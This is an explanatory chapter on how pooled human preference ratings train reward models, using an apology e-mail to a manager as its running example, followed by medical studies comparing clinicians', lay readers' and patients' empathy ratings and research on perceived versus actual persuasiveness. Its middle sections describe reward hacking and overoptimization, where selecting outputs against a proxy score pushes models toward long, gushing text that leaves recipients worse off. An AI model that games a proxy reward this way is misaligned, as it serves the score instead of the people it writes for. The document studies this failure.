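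Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, describe a case where error seems the better explanation. They asked 24 students to label sentences from TED talks according to a theory of evaluative language, which distinguishes among expressions of emotion, judgments of people's behavior and assessments of things. The students had studied the theory for only a semester, most of them were native speakers of German, and their agreement was low. AI models matched the labels of an experienced linguist better than they matched the students' labels. It would be strange to defend each student's answer as a valid perspective, because the theory defines the categories and some of the students hadn't mastered them. (The correct answers came from just one linguist, who wasn't a native speaker of English either, so a few of the students' "errors" may have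 been right.)

Which view fits Priya's message depends on the quality raters are judging. A rater who reads "I'm sorry if the late figures caused any inconvenience" as a full admission of fault has made an error, while one who thinks it unprofessional to use a first name may just be used to a different workplace. But when an attentive, fluent rater says that draft A doesn't move them, there is little to correct. Their reaction may be unusual, but Marcus may share it.

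A vote doesn't show which kind of disagreement produced it. If six out of ten raters choose draft A and four choose draft B, all ten may find the drafts nearly equal and would each choose A about 60 percent of the time if asked repeatedly. Or six may love emotional apologies and four may hate them, and each would make the same choice every time.

In the first case, Priya can send either draft without much worry. In the second, she should first find out which kind of reader Marcus is, because if he is one of the 40 percent, draft A will annoy him. A developer could tell the two cases apart by having the same raters judge the same drafts again a few weeks later, but teams rarely do this. Without that second round, both cases appear in the training data as the same six-to-four vote.

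## How ratings become a reward model and shape what a model writes

Training turns a six-to-four vote into a difference between two scores. The usual rule for this is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, sets it out in the form that developers use. The reward model gives each output *y* to a request *x* a score, *r*(*x*, *y*). For Priya's two drafts, call the difference between the scores *d*:

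> *d* = *r*(*x*, A) − *r*(*x*, B)
>
> probability that a rater chooses A = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

The second line is the *logistic function*. If the drafts have equal scores, *d* is 0 and the model predicts that half the raters will choose A. If A's score is 0.41 higher, the model predicts that 60 percent will choose A, and if it is 2 higher, 88 percent.

Training adjusts the scores to make a quantity called the *loss* as small as possible. Each comparison adds this much to it:

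> loss = −log(probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice)

If the model gives draft A a lead of 2, a rater who chooses A adds 0.13 to the loss, while a rater who chooses B adds 2.13 because the model gave that choice a low probability. With six votes for A and four for B, the average loss is 0.93. A lead of 0 would lower it to 0.69. The lowest average loss, 0.67, comes at a lead of 0.41, where the predicted share of votes for A matches the actual 60%.

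Developers usually collect one or a few votes on each pair of drafts, seldom as many as ten, but they do this for a great many pairs. From these votes, the reward model learns which features of a message tend to win.

### No symbol for Marcus

The formula includes a request and two drafts, but no term for the recipient. If two people send the same request for an apology, the reward model gives the same drafts the same scores, even if one person is writing to a close friend and the other to someone who is about to resign.

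Information about the recipient can enter the formula only through *x*, the text of the request. If Priya adds "Marcus is my manager and hates long e-mails", the reward model can score draft A lower, but only if it has learned how such a remark should affect the score. That requires earlier raters to have seen similar remarks and taken them into account.

Elle's results suggest that reward models don't always make much use of this kind of information. She gave them survey questions along with a description of a person from a particular group, such as a woman or a member of a certain religion. The descriptions hardly moved the models' scores toward that group's answers. The models were older and the questions were about opinions, so a current model may well do better with a plain remark about long e-mails.

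### Two kinds of reader

The missing recipient matters most when raters and recipients differ in their mix of tastes. Suppose there are two kinds of reader. *Sentimental readers* prefer draft A to draft B 80 percent of the time, and *brisk readers* prefer it 30 percent of the time. Suppose also that 70 percent of the raters are sentimental, but only 20 percent of the people who receive such apologies are. Draft A's share of the raters' choices is then

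> 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65

and its share among recipients, if anyone asked them, would be

> 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40

| Group | Share who are sentimental | A's share of choices | A's lead in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 70% | 65% | 0.62 |
| Break-even point | 40% | 50% | 0 |
| Recipients | 20% | 40% | −0.41 |

The reward model learns to score draft A 0.62 higher than the other draft, but to reflect how recipients judge them, it should score A 0.41 lower. It therefore learns the wrong ranking, even though every rater chose honestly and the training worked perfectly.

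The mix of raters doesn't have to match the mix of recipients exactly. As long as more than 40 percent of recipients are sentimental, A is the right choice for recipients as a group, so the model ranks the drafts correctly. If 50 percent were sentimental, the raters would exaggerate A's lead but still rank A first.

Even the correct ranking would give many recipients the draft they like less. If the system always wrote draft B, 60 percent of recipients would get the draft they prefer. That would rise to 72 percent if the request revealed whether each recipient was sentimental or brisk, and the system sent A to the sentimental ones and B to the brisk ones. A sentence from Priya about Marcus's taste could therefore help as much as a moderate improvement in the pool of raters.

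The same person might be a sentimental reader when rating one apology from a stranger and a brisk reader when receiving a friend's third apology this month. Giving the brisk raters more weight would then only partly correct the ranking, because some of the difference comes from whether someone is rating the message or receiving it.

### What pooled choices converge to

It's easy to see what the reward model learns with two drafts and a known mix of readers. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out the general case. It uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the rater's taste, their mood or the instructions they were following.

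A reward model trained on pooled choices provably ranks outputs by their *Borda count*, a term taken from an old voting rule. Here, an output's Borda count is the average probability that it beats the other outputs. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model free to give each output any score.

This rule can give odd results. A third draft, C, might say only "Sorry about the figures. They're attached." Suppose 60 percent of raters rank the drafts A, B, C, and the other 40 percent, who can't stand gushing, rank them B, C, A.

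| Draft | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Draft B gets the highest score, although 60 percent of raters prefer A to B. If the raters had never seen draft C, A would have scored higher. This may be a good result here, since no rater ranked B last. But the ranking of A and B depends partly on which other drafts the developer showed the raters.

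A bigger worry is that a choice between two drafts doesn't show how strongly the rater prefers one. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises high-school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about grants for poorer students. Others might be unable to afford college without this information. If the developer trains on users' choices, the chatbot will follow the majority's mild preference and stop mentioning the grants.

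The same could happen with apologies. Say that seven out of ten recipients would like draft A one point more than draft B, and the other three would like it five points less because they find it insincere. A would win 70 percent of the comparisons, but recipients would be 0.8 points worse off with it on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from choices alone.

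They also found that pooling is harmless when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every output, because the reward model's ranking then generally matches the ranking by average benefit. Draft A probably doesn't meet this condition, because people's reactions to "With heartfelt regret" vary more than their reactions to an attached spreadsheet.

To detect hidden context, the researchers trained reward models that give each output a range of scores rather than a single score. They tested these models on a public dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. In one version of the method, the text explained 89 percent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77 percent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 percent when the two were combined. A dataset that mixed raters told to judge only the language with raters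 told to imagine a colleague's e-mail might show a similar drop. From a wide range of scores for draft A, a developer would learn that the draft divides readers, but would not learn which side Marcus is on.

### What selection does to the gap

So far the reward model has only ranked drafts. It can help or harm people once a developer uses it to change what they receive. The simplest way is *best-of-n* selection, in which the system writes *n* drafts and sends Priya the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning also favors high-scoring drafts, by training the model to write them more often.

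Suppose that raters' scores and recipients' reactions have a correlation of 0.4 across possible drafts of an apology. The figure is made up, and it is lower than 0.66, the limit that the previous section calculated for predicting one further rater. Measure both scores and reactions in standard deviations from the average draft. If scores follow a bell curve, the highest of 16 drafts will on average be 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Recipients get only part of that:

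> recipients' gain = correlation × gain in rater score = 0.4 × 1.77 = 0.71

| Drafts to choose from | Gain in rater score | Recipients' gain | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.30 | 1.94 |

A weak measure of what people want can still be worth using to select drafts, because recipients do benefit. With 16 drafts, a given recipient has about a 77 percent chance of liking the selected one better than an average draft, compared with 50 percent for a draft picked at random.

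But the shortfall grows with every row. A developer who monitors only the raters' scores would think the top-rated of 100 drafts was 2.51 standard deviations better than average, but for recipients it is only 1 standard deviation better. If Marcus could read all 100 and choose for himself, his choice would be 2.51 standard deviations better for him.

A real system selects messages by the reward model's score, which imperfectly predicts raters' judgments. Suppose the score had a correlation of 0.8 with those judgments, and the reward model's errors were unrelated to recipients' tastes. With a correlation of 0.4 between raters and recipients, the correlation between the reward model and recipients would be 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.32. Picking the best of 16 messages by the reward model's score would then improve the result for recipients by an average of 0.57 standard deviations.

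### When selection stops helping

The table's figures for the gain in score depend on scores following a bell curve. Multiplying them by 0.4 also requires recipients' average reaction to rise in a straight line with the score, even for drafts with extreme scores. This holds if score and reaction are jointly normal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives a closely related result. If the score is the true value plus independent error, and both the true value and the error are normally distributed, selection raises the true value by less than the score suggests, but the true value keeps rising as selection gets stronger.

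It can stop if recipients like something only in moderation. Imagine that raters give a draft one point for each sentence about feelings, while Marcus likes the first two such sentences and then starts to tire of them (the scores are made up):

| Sentences about feelings | Rater score | Marcus's reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | −5 |

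Before preference training, the model's drafts contain at most two of these sentences. Anyone who compared the raters' judgments with Marcus's on those drafts would find close agreement. Training then pushes the model toward four or five sentences, which leave Marcus no better off than none would, or much worse off. Gao and colleagues mention a real case in which models ended up writing very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones.

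*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds this possibility into its definition of *reward hacking*. A stand-in for what people want is reasonable if it correlates with what they want on the original model's outputs. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the stand-in leaves people worse off than the original model did. In the table, four sentences leave Marcus no worse off than a draft with none, but already worse off than most of the drafts the model used to write.

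Gao and colleagues measured how far a developer can push. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimized against those, and checked the results with the large one. Its scores rose at first and later fell. For best-of-*n* selection, they fitted the gain with this formula:

> true gain = *d* × (α − β × *d*)

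Here *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far selection has moved the outputs from what the original model would write. The gain peaks when *d* reaches α/(2β) and shrinks after that. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so developers could push further before the gain began to shrink.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how this depends on the number of comparisons, again using a large reward model in place of people. The best gain a developer could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the simplest form of their law, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, raises the achievable gain by only about 40 percent. The pattern held even when random noise reversed a third of the choices.

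Neither experiment involved recipients or human raters. Both measured the gap between a reward model and the source of its labels. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out another gap, between the labels and what people really want. The gap between raters and recipients is of that kind. More comparisons bring the reward model closer to the raters and allow stronger selection, but they don't change the correlation of 0.4 between raters and recipients.

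Extreme errors could also make the gain stall. If a stray phrase occasionally earned a draft an enormous score, the highest-scoring of 100 drafts would usually be one containing that phrase, and recipients would gain almost nothing. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that when errors have such "heavy tails", the reward can rise without limit while the outputs stay no better than the original model's. The reward models they examined didn't seem to have such errors.

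Developers usually guard against these failures by penalizing the model for moving too far from its original writing. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, the weaker the correlation between the stand-in and the real goal, the stronger the penalty needs to be. This suggests that developers should be more cautious with the tone of an apology than with the clarity of a recipe, where raters and readers want much the same thing. But developers who have never asked recipients how messages read to them don't know how strong the correlation is.

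The calculation also treats recipients' tastes as fixed, but if millions of people send apologies in the style of draft A, Marcus may suspect from the style alone that a machine wrote the one he receives.

### Leanings from the model itself

Some of a reward model's preferences don't come from the choices it was trained on. Elle tested seven open reward models to see whose opinions they favor. She gave each model multiple-choice survey questions, converted its scores for the answers into percentages, and compared these with the percentages of people who had chosen each answer, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

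On one of her datasets, the best-matching model scored 0.930 against all respondents together and the worst scored 0.732. The match depended more on the model than on the demographic group. Some of the difference between models may be an artifact, though, because a model that spreads its scores widely puts nearly all the weight on one answer, which will rarely match the answers of a divided public.

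The models were more alike in which groups they matched best and worst. On the other dataset, their rankings of the groups had an average correlation of 0.67, and the models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. The rankings were very similar for income groups (0.91) but almost unrelated for citizenship (0.05). These results cover opinions on social and political questions, mostly from models that Elle tested in 2024, so we can't tell from them who would like draft A.

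*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why the choice of model matters, and its evidence bears more closely on warmth. Developers build a reward model from a language model already trained on a vast amount of text. The researchers gave ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma, prompts like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and looked at the score for every word in each model's vocabulary.

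The Gemma-based models tended to give higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", while the Llama-based ones tended to give higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom. One developer had trained a pair of reward models on the same preference data, yet one gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and the other to versions of "Freedom". Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the original language models, before any preference training. The difference persisted when they trained new reward models with identical data and settings.

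Two developers could therefore buy the same ratings and get reward models that score warmth differently. One-word answers are very different from apologies, and the effect was medium-sized, so a clear majority for one draft would probably outweigh it, but a close split like the one between drafts A and B might not.

### What reward models learn from the choices

A reward model can also learn the wrong lesson from a rater who chose well. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained the same reward model in 25 separate runs, each on a different part of a dataset. Each pair of answers was included in 20 runs and left out of the other 5. If the model predicted the human choice well only when it had trained on that pair, it had memorized the choice instead of learning a rule that covered it.

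When people preferred the longer answer or the one that did what the user asked, the model could predict their choice even for pairs it hadn't seen. It had to memorize many of the exceptions, such as pairs where someone preferred the shorter answer. In one of the two datasets, the pairs it memorized most included some where the preferred answer was a single word.

Suppose a careful rater chooses draft B over the longer draft A, as Marcus would. The reward model may learn this preference only for that pair and keep rewarding length everywhere else. In that case, the rater's agreement with Marcus would not improve the next apology the model writes.

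The model also memorized pairs where the person strongly preferred one answer, which can reduce the training loss without helping with new cases. Verhoeven and colleagues would rather it had memorized the subtle and controversial pairs, which probably include most choices about tone. It learned accidental patterns from the way the data was collected, too. In one dataset, it learned to recognize the style of particular chatbots that people tended to like. In the other, its predictions were much worse for unfamiliar choices by people with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second round of recruitment.

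These reward models were small, though a larger one from the same family gave similar results. The analysis is correlational, so it doesn't prove what causes a score. Commercial reward models may handle short answers better.

### Human and AI e-mails compared

If preference training favors drafts like A, AI-written e-mails should differ from human ones in a predictable direction. In *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs*, Nguyen, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared over 600 e-mails by people and AI models. The e-mails came from a game in which the player works in the human resources department of a fictional company and solves problems by e-mail. One task, very like Priya's, asks for a "warm, professional email" telling Sam, a new employee, that he can't have a private office.

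An AI model scored each paragraph from 1 to 7 for empathy and for formality. Nearly all the AI-written e-mails scored high on both, while the human-written ones varied far more. When AI models rewrote the human e-mails, the rewrites moved toward the same warm, formal style. When the researchers told one model to make e-mails cold and casual, it failed until they gave it human examples to imitate.

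The study can't show that raters are responsible for this style, because it tested only finished models and had no versions from before preference training to compare them with. The style might come from the original training text, as did the leanings that Christian and colleagues found, or from the examples that developers use to teach a model to follow instructions. The model may also simply be following the request, if it was asked for a warm, professional e-mail.

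The human e-mails are also an awkward baseline because some of them don't reflect how most people write at work. The people who wrote them were playing a game, and some lost patience after repeated failures. One player threatened to kill the fictional employee if he made another mistake. The researchers also checked the AI model's tone scores against human judgments on only four e-mails, and the paper's text and table report different levels of agreement for those four.

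The game also had no human recipients. The AI model GPT-4o played Sam, writing his replies and a note of what he privately thought. A second copy of GPT-4o decided whether the player's e-mail had succeeded. Its instructions for Sam's request were that the e-mail should convince him and that "what he actually thinks should matter less." The best AI writer passed 54 percent of the time and the human players 23.5 percent, but these rates reflect what one AI model accepts as a good e-mail and are little evidence of how a real Sam would feel.

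The AI judges didn't all agree either. Weaker models tended to rate e-mails favorably for reminding Sam that his new salary was higher than his old one, while stronger models labeled the reminder condescending or risky. Agreement was higher among the most capable judges, with an alpha of about 0.5. Since AI models now do much of the rating, a developer who replaced a weaker AI rater with a stronger one could change which tone is rated highest, even if recipients' preferences stayed the same.

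A developer could find out what the ratings contribute by saving a copy of a model just before preference training, then having the saved copy and the trained model answer the same requests. Training more copies on choices from different groups of raters would show how much the style depends on who did the rating. Outside researchers can do this only with models whose developers publish the earlier versions, but a laboratory that trains its own models would only need to find recipients to read the messages.

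## Raters checked against patients and campaign audiences

Researchers in medicine and public health have compared the judgments of stand-in raters with those of people closer to the real audience. Medical researchers have asked clinicians, lay readers and patients to judge written replies to patients' questions. Public health researchers have asked people how persuasive a message seems and then measured whether it persuades anyone. Neither group studies apologies between colleagues, but both have had to decide when a stand-in's judgment is good enough to use in place of the audience's.

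The medical studies mostly measure empathy, which is about the closest measure to warmth in medical research. Many of them tested chatbots that are now several generations old, so their findings about how well chatbots write are mostly out of date. They are still useful for comparing judges, because different kinds of people read the same replies.

### Clinicians as judges

The best-known study is *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023). The researchers had ChatGPT answer 195 questions that verified doctors had answered for free on a Reddit forum. Three health professionals read each question with both answers, unlabeled and in random order. They preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6 percent of the 585 judgments, and rated 45.1 percent of its answers empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6 percent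 of the doctors' answers.

All five judges were clinicians who had co-written the paper. The texts they compared were very different, with the doctors' answers averaging 52 words and the chatbot's 211. One doctor told someone who had splashed bleach in an eye only that it sounded as if they would be fine, that they should flush the eye, and that they could call Poison Control. The chatbot began by saying it was sorry to hear what had happened. It's much easier to tell which of those replies is more empathetic than to choose between drafts A and B, which are both meant to be kind.

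### Lay readers

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, reused 65 of the same questions and their answers with laypeople recruited online instead of clinicians. They told participants to imagine being the patient who had asked the question. After the researchers removed everyone who failed a check on attention or understanding, 1,454 people remained. Each read only one answer, so nobody compared two.

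They also rated the chatbot as more empathetic, by 3.25 to 2.60 on a five-point scale. Clinicians who compared pairs and lay people who imagined being the patient therefore favored the same source. This suggests that the raters' role and the rating format don't change which source they favor, at least when the texts differ this much.

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, compared AI and clinician replies to 59 messages that patients had sent to their own clinicians. Six clinicians rated the replies for empathy and quality of information. Thirty lay people from a research registry rated their satisfaction with the replies, giving the AI replies an average of 3.96 out of 5 and the clinician replies 3.05.

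Kim and colleagues report that the lay readers and clinicians sometimes disagreed, but the evidence for this is weak. The lay readers were most satisfied with the AI's replies about heart problems, while the clinicians gave their highest ratings for quality and empathy to replies about hormonal conditions such as diabetes. However, the lay readers' averages for the two topics were 4.09 and 4.00, a difference well within the margin of error. The groups also answered different questions, and someone can be satisfied with a reply that isn't especially empathetic. The lay readers saw only the AI system that the clinicians had already rated best, so the study couldn't show whether they would have picked a different one.

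### Patients reading other people's questions

Patients may judge differently from healthy volunteers because they know what it is like to wait for an answer. In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* (Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues, 2024), 64 patients from a German hospital and nearby practices read questions that other people had posted on a medical website. They rated the answers given by the site's doctors and by ChatGPT, without knowing which was which. Fifteen specialists rated the same answers, each in their own field. These are the average scores for empathy, out of 5:

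| Judges | ChatGPT | Website's doctors | ChatGPT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 4.18 | 2.70 | 1.48 |
| Specialists | 4.49 | 3.07 | 1.42 |

The specialists rated both sources about a third of a point higher than the patients did. This error cancels when the sources are compared, so the lead is almost the same in both groups' ratings.

The groups differed more about which answers would help. The specialists also marked answers that contained potentially harmful advice, and 16 of ChatGPT's 100 answers were marked by at least one specialist. The specialists rated those 16 as less useful than the rest (3.93 against 4.59), but the patients' ratings showed no such drop.

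Some of this difference comes from the study's design, because the specialists who marked an answer as harmful were also among those who rated its usefulness. But we would also expect a difference because recognizing one of the errors required knowing that gallstones larger than three centimeters are more likely to lead to cancer, and few patients know that. The intended reader of a message isn't necessarily a good judge of everything in it. A patient can better judge whether a reply feels kind, while a doctor can better judge whether it is safe to follow. If Priya's message to Marcus explained a tax rule, an accountant would be a better judge of the explanation than Marcus, but not of the apology.

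### The same replies, opposite verdicts

The judges have mostly agreed so far, but they disagreed in Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*. The researchers collected 4,257 written consultations between Chinese oncologists and people with cancer, and had GPT-4 answer the same messages. A panel of three oncologists and a panel of 20 cancer patients judged both sets of replies.

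The researchers separated consultations that mainly explained something, such as a scan result, from those that involved a treatment decision. The averages below, on a scale from 1 to 5, are calculated from the paper's counts of each empathy rating.

| Type of consultation | Judges | Doctors' replies | Chatbot's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Oncologists | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Explanation | Patients | 3.7 | 3.6 |
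| Treatment decision | Oncologists | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Treatment decision | Patients | 3.9 | 2.6 |

The oncologists found the chatbot more empathetic in both types of consultation, while the patients slightly preferred the doctors' explanations and strongly preferred their replies about treatment. The patients gave the doctors higher scores than the oncologists did and gave the chatbot lower ones, so the oncologists' error doesn't cancel out when the chatbot is compared with the doctors. In both types of consultation, the chatbot scored about 1.6 points worse relative to the doctors when patients were judging. A reward model trained on the oncologists' ratings would learn to prefer the chatbot's way of writing about treatment, which the patients disliked.

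Bai and colleagues suggest that the oncologists credited the chatbot for completeness. Its replies added words of comfort, advice about daily life and reminders about check-ups, whereas the doctors mostly wrote about the disease. A patient may not be able to find the important sentence in a long reply at a glance, as a specialist can, and a reply that leaves them confused about their treatment is unlikely to feel caring.

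Trust is another possible reason. The patients considered 93 percent of the doctors' replies about treatment at least moderately trustworthy, but only about half of the chatbot's. People who don't trust advice about their cancer may not rate it as very empathetic, even if it is kindly phrased. Ruben and colleagues also cite research in which lay people tended to define a doctor's empathy by the quality of the whole relationship, while doctors put more weight on their own emotional experience. The two panels may have scored the replies differently partly because they meant different things by empathy.

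The result calls for caution, partly because the medical side of the comparison rests on only three people. The 20 unpaid patients also each had to judge about 425 consultations within two months, which must have tired some of them out. In *Patient perceptions of empathy in physician and artificial intelligence chatbot responses* (Chen, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, people with cancer rated chatbots' replies to questions about cancer as more empathetic than doctors'. The two papers used different questions and different doctors, so both results can be right, but cancer patients clearly don't always prefer the doctor.

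*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025), a review of 15 comparisons, includes a smaller disagreement. In one comparison, rheumatologists and people with lupus rated answers about the disease from 0 to 10. For answers in Chinese, the rheumatologists put the chatbot ahead by 0.48 points and the patients by 0.18. For answers in English, the rheumatologists put it ahead by 0.13 points and the patients by 1.32. Because the group with the stronger preference changed with the language, a developer couldn't fix the doctors' ratings by adding or subtracting the same amount in both languages.

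### When the doctors were told to be kind

In most of these studies, the doctors answered as they normally would, often in a hurry. Kokita, Haruna and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*. They wrote three scenarios about dying patients in intensive care, each with five questions from the patient or family. Some doctors wrote answers alone, following instructions to be clear and empathetic. GPT-5 wrote a second set, and other doctors revised GPT-5 drafts to make a third.

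Thirty doctors and nurses and 15 people from outside health care rated all the answers for empathy, from 1 to 5. These are the median scores:

| Judges | Doctor alone | AI alone | AI draft revised by a doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health professionals | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Other people | 3.0 | 3.3 | 4.1 |

Both groups clearly preferred the revised drafts. In the main analysis, neither group rated the doctors' answers significantly differently from those the AI wrote alone. Chatbots may therefore have outscored doctors in earlier studies partly because those doctors wrote in a hurry, although the language and subject also differed here. The AI's answers were the shortest of the three sets this time, and length didn't explain the ratings.

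The two groups agreed with each other, although individual judges within each group often did not. Kokita and colleagues measured agreement between individual judges with an intraclass correlation, which, like alpha, is 1 when judges agree perfectly. For empathy, the correlation was 0.28 in both groups. By the square-root rule for panels, even the average of an unlimited number of such judges would correlate at only about 0.53 with one further judge's score. A hospital could reasonably conclude from this study that families will generally prefer the revised drafts, but it would still often be wrong about which of two answers a particular family member would find kinder.

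### What a label changes

The judges in the studies above mostly didn't know who had written what, while a real patient often has a belief about it. Ruben and colleagues told some readers that a doctor had written the answer and others that a chatbot had, regardless of the truth. The average empathy ratings were:

| Answer's real author | Readers who believed a doctor wrote it | Readers who believed a chatbot wrote it |
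|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Doctor | 2.58 | 2.33 |

Believing that a chatbot wrote the answer lowered its score by 0.35 points when a chatbot had written it and by 0.25 points when a doctor had. The difference between these two drops could easily be due to chance.

Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, found much the same with 1,455 members of a patient committee at Duke University's health system. The members read replies to three invented messages, about a prescription refill, a side effect and a possible cancer. They were 0.30 points more satisfied on a five-point scale with replies that AI had written, and felt more cared for. Labeling a reply as written by AI rather than by the doctor lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points. Again, this drop didn't depend detectably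 on who had written the reply. Replies with no label did about as well as those labeled as a doctor's, which suggests that people assume a human author unless told otherwise.

These even losses are some evidence against the earlier suggestion that draft A would lose more than draft B if Marcus found out about the AI. But the replies contained a lot of medical information, so neither experiment tested a text as full of personal feeling as draft A. Cavalier and colleagues also note that their sample may have been too small to detect an uneven effect.

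The Duke study is also limited because it used only three patient messages, with one human reply and one AI reply to each. It had well over a thousand readers, so we can be fairly certain how people like them respond to those six replies. But we can conclude much less about AI replies in general, because a different six might have produced a different gap.

### The patient who asked

We can now sort the studies by who did the judging.

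| Judges | Studies | Result for empathy or satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | Ayers and colleagues; parts of Kim, Armbruster, Bai and Kokita and their colleagues | Mostly favored AI over doctors; no clear difference in Kokita's study |
| Lay readers | Ruben and colleagues; parts of Kim and Kokita and their colleagues | Favored AI; no clear difference in Kokita's study |
| Patients judging replies to others, or to invented messages | Cavalier and colleagues; Chen and colleagues; parts of Armbruster and Bai and their colleagues | Favored AI, except in Bai's study |
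| The patient who asked | None of the 15 studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed | Unknown |

The last row corresponds to Marcus. Howcroft and colleagues searched for studies up to November 2024 and found 15, all of which used only observers as judges. They pooled 13 of the studies and estimated that an observer who compares a reply from ChatGPT with one from a health professional has a 73 percent chance of finding ChatGPT's more empathetic. They say that patients might have answered differently, and cite earlier research in which clinicians and their patients rated empathy differently.

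One of the 15 studies took place at a hospital reception desk, where a nurse and an AI system together handled questions from people who had come for appointments. It had the largest sample in the review, with 2,164 live queries. Although the patients were present, the empathy scores came from people who read transcripts afterwards.

Studies of tools that draft replies for doctors to edit show a similar pattern. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, found 23 studies, of which 21 used clinical experts and only five used patients or lay people (some used both). Seven of the studies took place in working hospital systems, where patients could receive a reply that began as an AI draft, but the researchers mostly asked the clinicians what they thought of the drafts. One team also consulted five patient advisers, who rated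 replies to other people's messages.

This is understandable. Hospitals remove names from messages before sharing them with researchers, so the researchers can't contact the senders. Asking a frightened patient to compare two answers about a possible cancer would also be unkind, and giving them only the chatbot's answer might be unsafe. Priya's case has few of these obstacles. Outside medicine, people in Yin and colleagues' experiment on feeling heard, described earlier, judged replies to their own troubles without much difficulty.

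Reviews can make the gap between raters' and recipients' judgments hard to see. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI assistance raised empathy by about one standard deviation across four studies, and concludes that such tools may improve patients' experience. But the review mixes clinicians' ratings (the 45.1 and 4.6 percent from Ayers and colleagues) with patients' ratings (the 4.18 and 2.70 from Armbruster and colleagues), so someone who reads only the pooled result can't tell whose reaction it describes.

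The medical studies give developers who train a model to write warmly some support for using stand-in raters when one text is attentive and the other is curt. Clinicians, lay people and patients usually agreed about such pairs. But in the study by Bai and colleagues, the panels disagreed most about treatment decisions, where the patient has the most at stake. Apologies also tend to matter more to the recipient than to anyone else.

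### Seeming persuasive and being persuasive

Public health campaigns face a similar problem. An agency may have twenty advertisements against smoking and enough money to broadcast two. Finding out which ones make people quit would take months, so the agency shows them to a few hundred people and asks how convincing they are. Researchers call these ratings *perceived effectiveness*. *Actual effectiveness* is the change that the advertisement causes in people's attitudes, intentions or behavior.

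A rater who picks the better apology is also rating perceived effectiveness. But campaign researchers usually get their ratings from the kind of people the campaign is for, and often from the same people whose attitudes they then measure. Their studies therefore largely avoid the problem of raters judging on behalf of strangers, and test whether even members of the audience can tell which message works.

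The standard evidence in favor of such ratings is a 2007 meta-analysis by James Dillard, Kirsten Weber and Renee Vail, *The Relationship Between the Perceived and Actual Effectiveness of Persuasive Messages*. Across 40 studies, they found a correlation of 0.41 between perceived and actual effectiveness after correcting for measurement error, which is respectable for something as hard to predict as persuasion. People who rated a message as more effective also tended to be more persuaded by it.

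### Across people and across messages

Daniel O'Keefe, a persuasion researcher, objected that this kind of correlation doesn't show which message will work better, which is what the agency wants to know. It may only show which people are easier to persuade.

A small made-up example shows how a message's ratings can fail to match its effect on attitudes. Three people see message 1 and three others see message 2. Each person rates the message they saw from 1 to 7, and the researchers measure how much that person's attitude changes.

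| Message | Viewer | Rating | Change in attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | Ben | 6 | 2 |
| 1 | Chloe | 7 | 3 |
| **1** | **Average** | **6** | **2** |
| 2 | Dev | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | Ella | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | Femi | 6 | 4 |
| **2** | **Average** | **5** | **3** |

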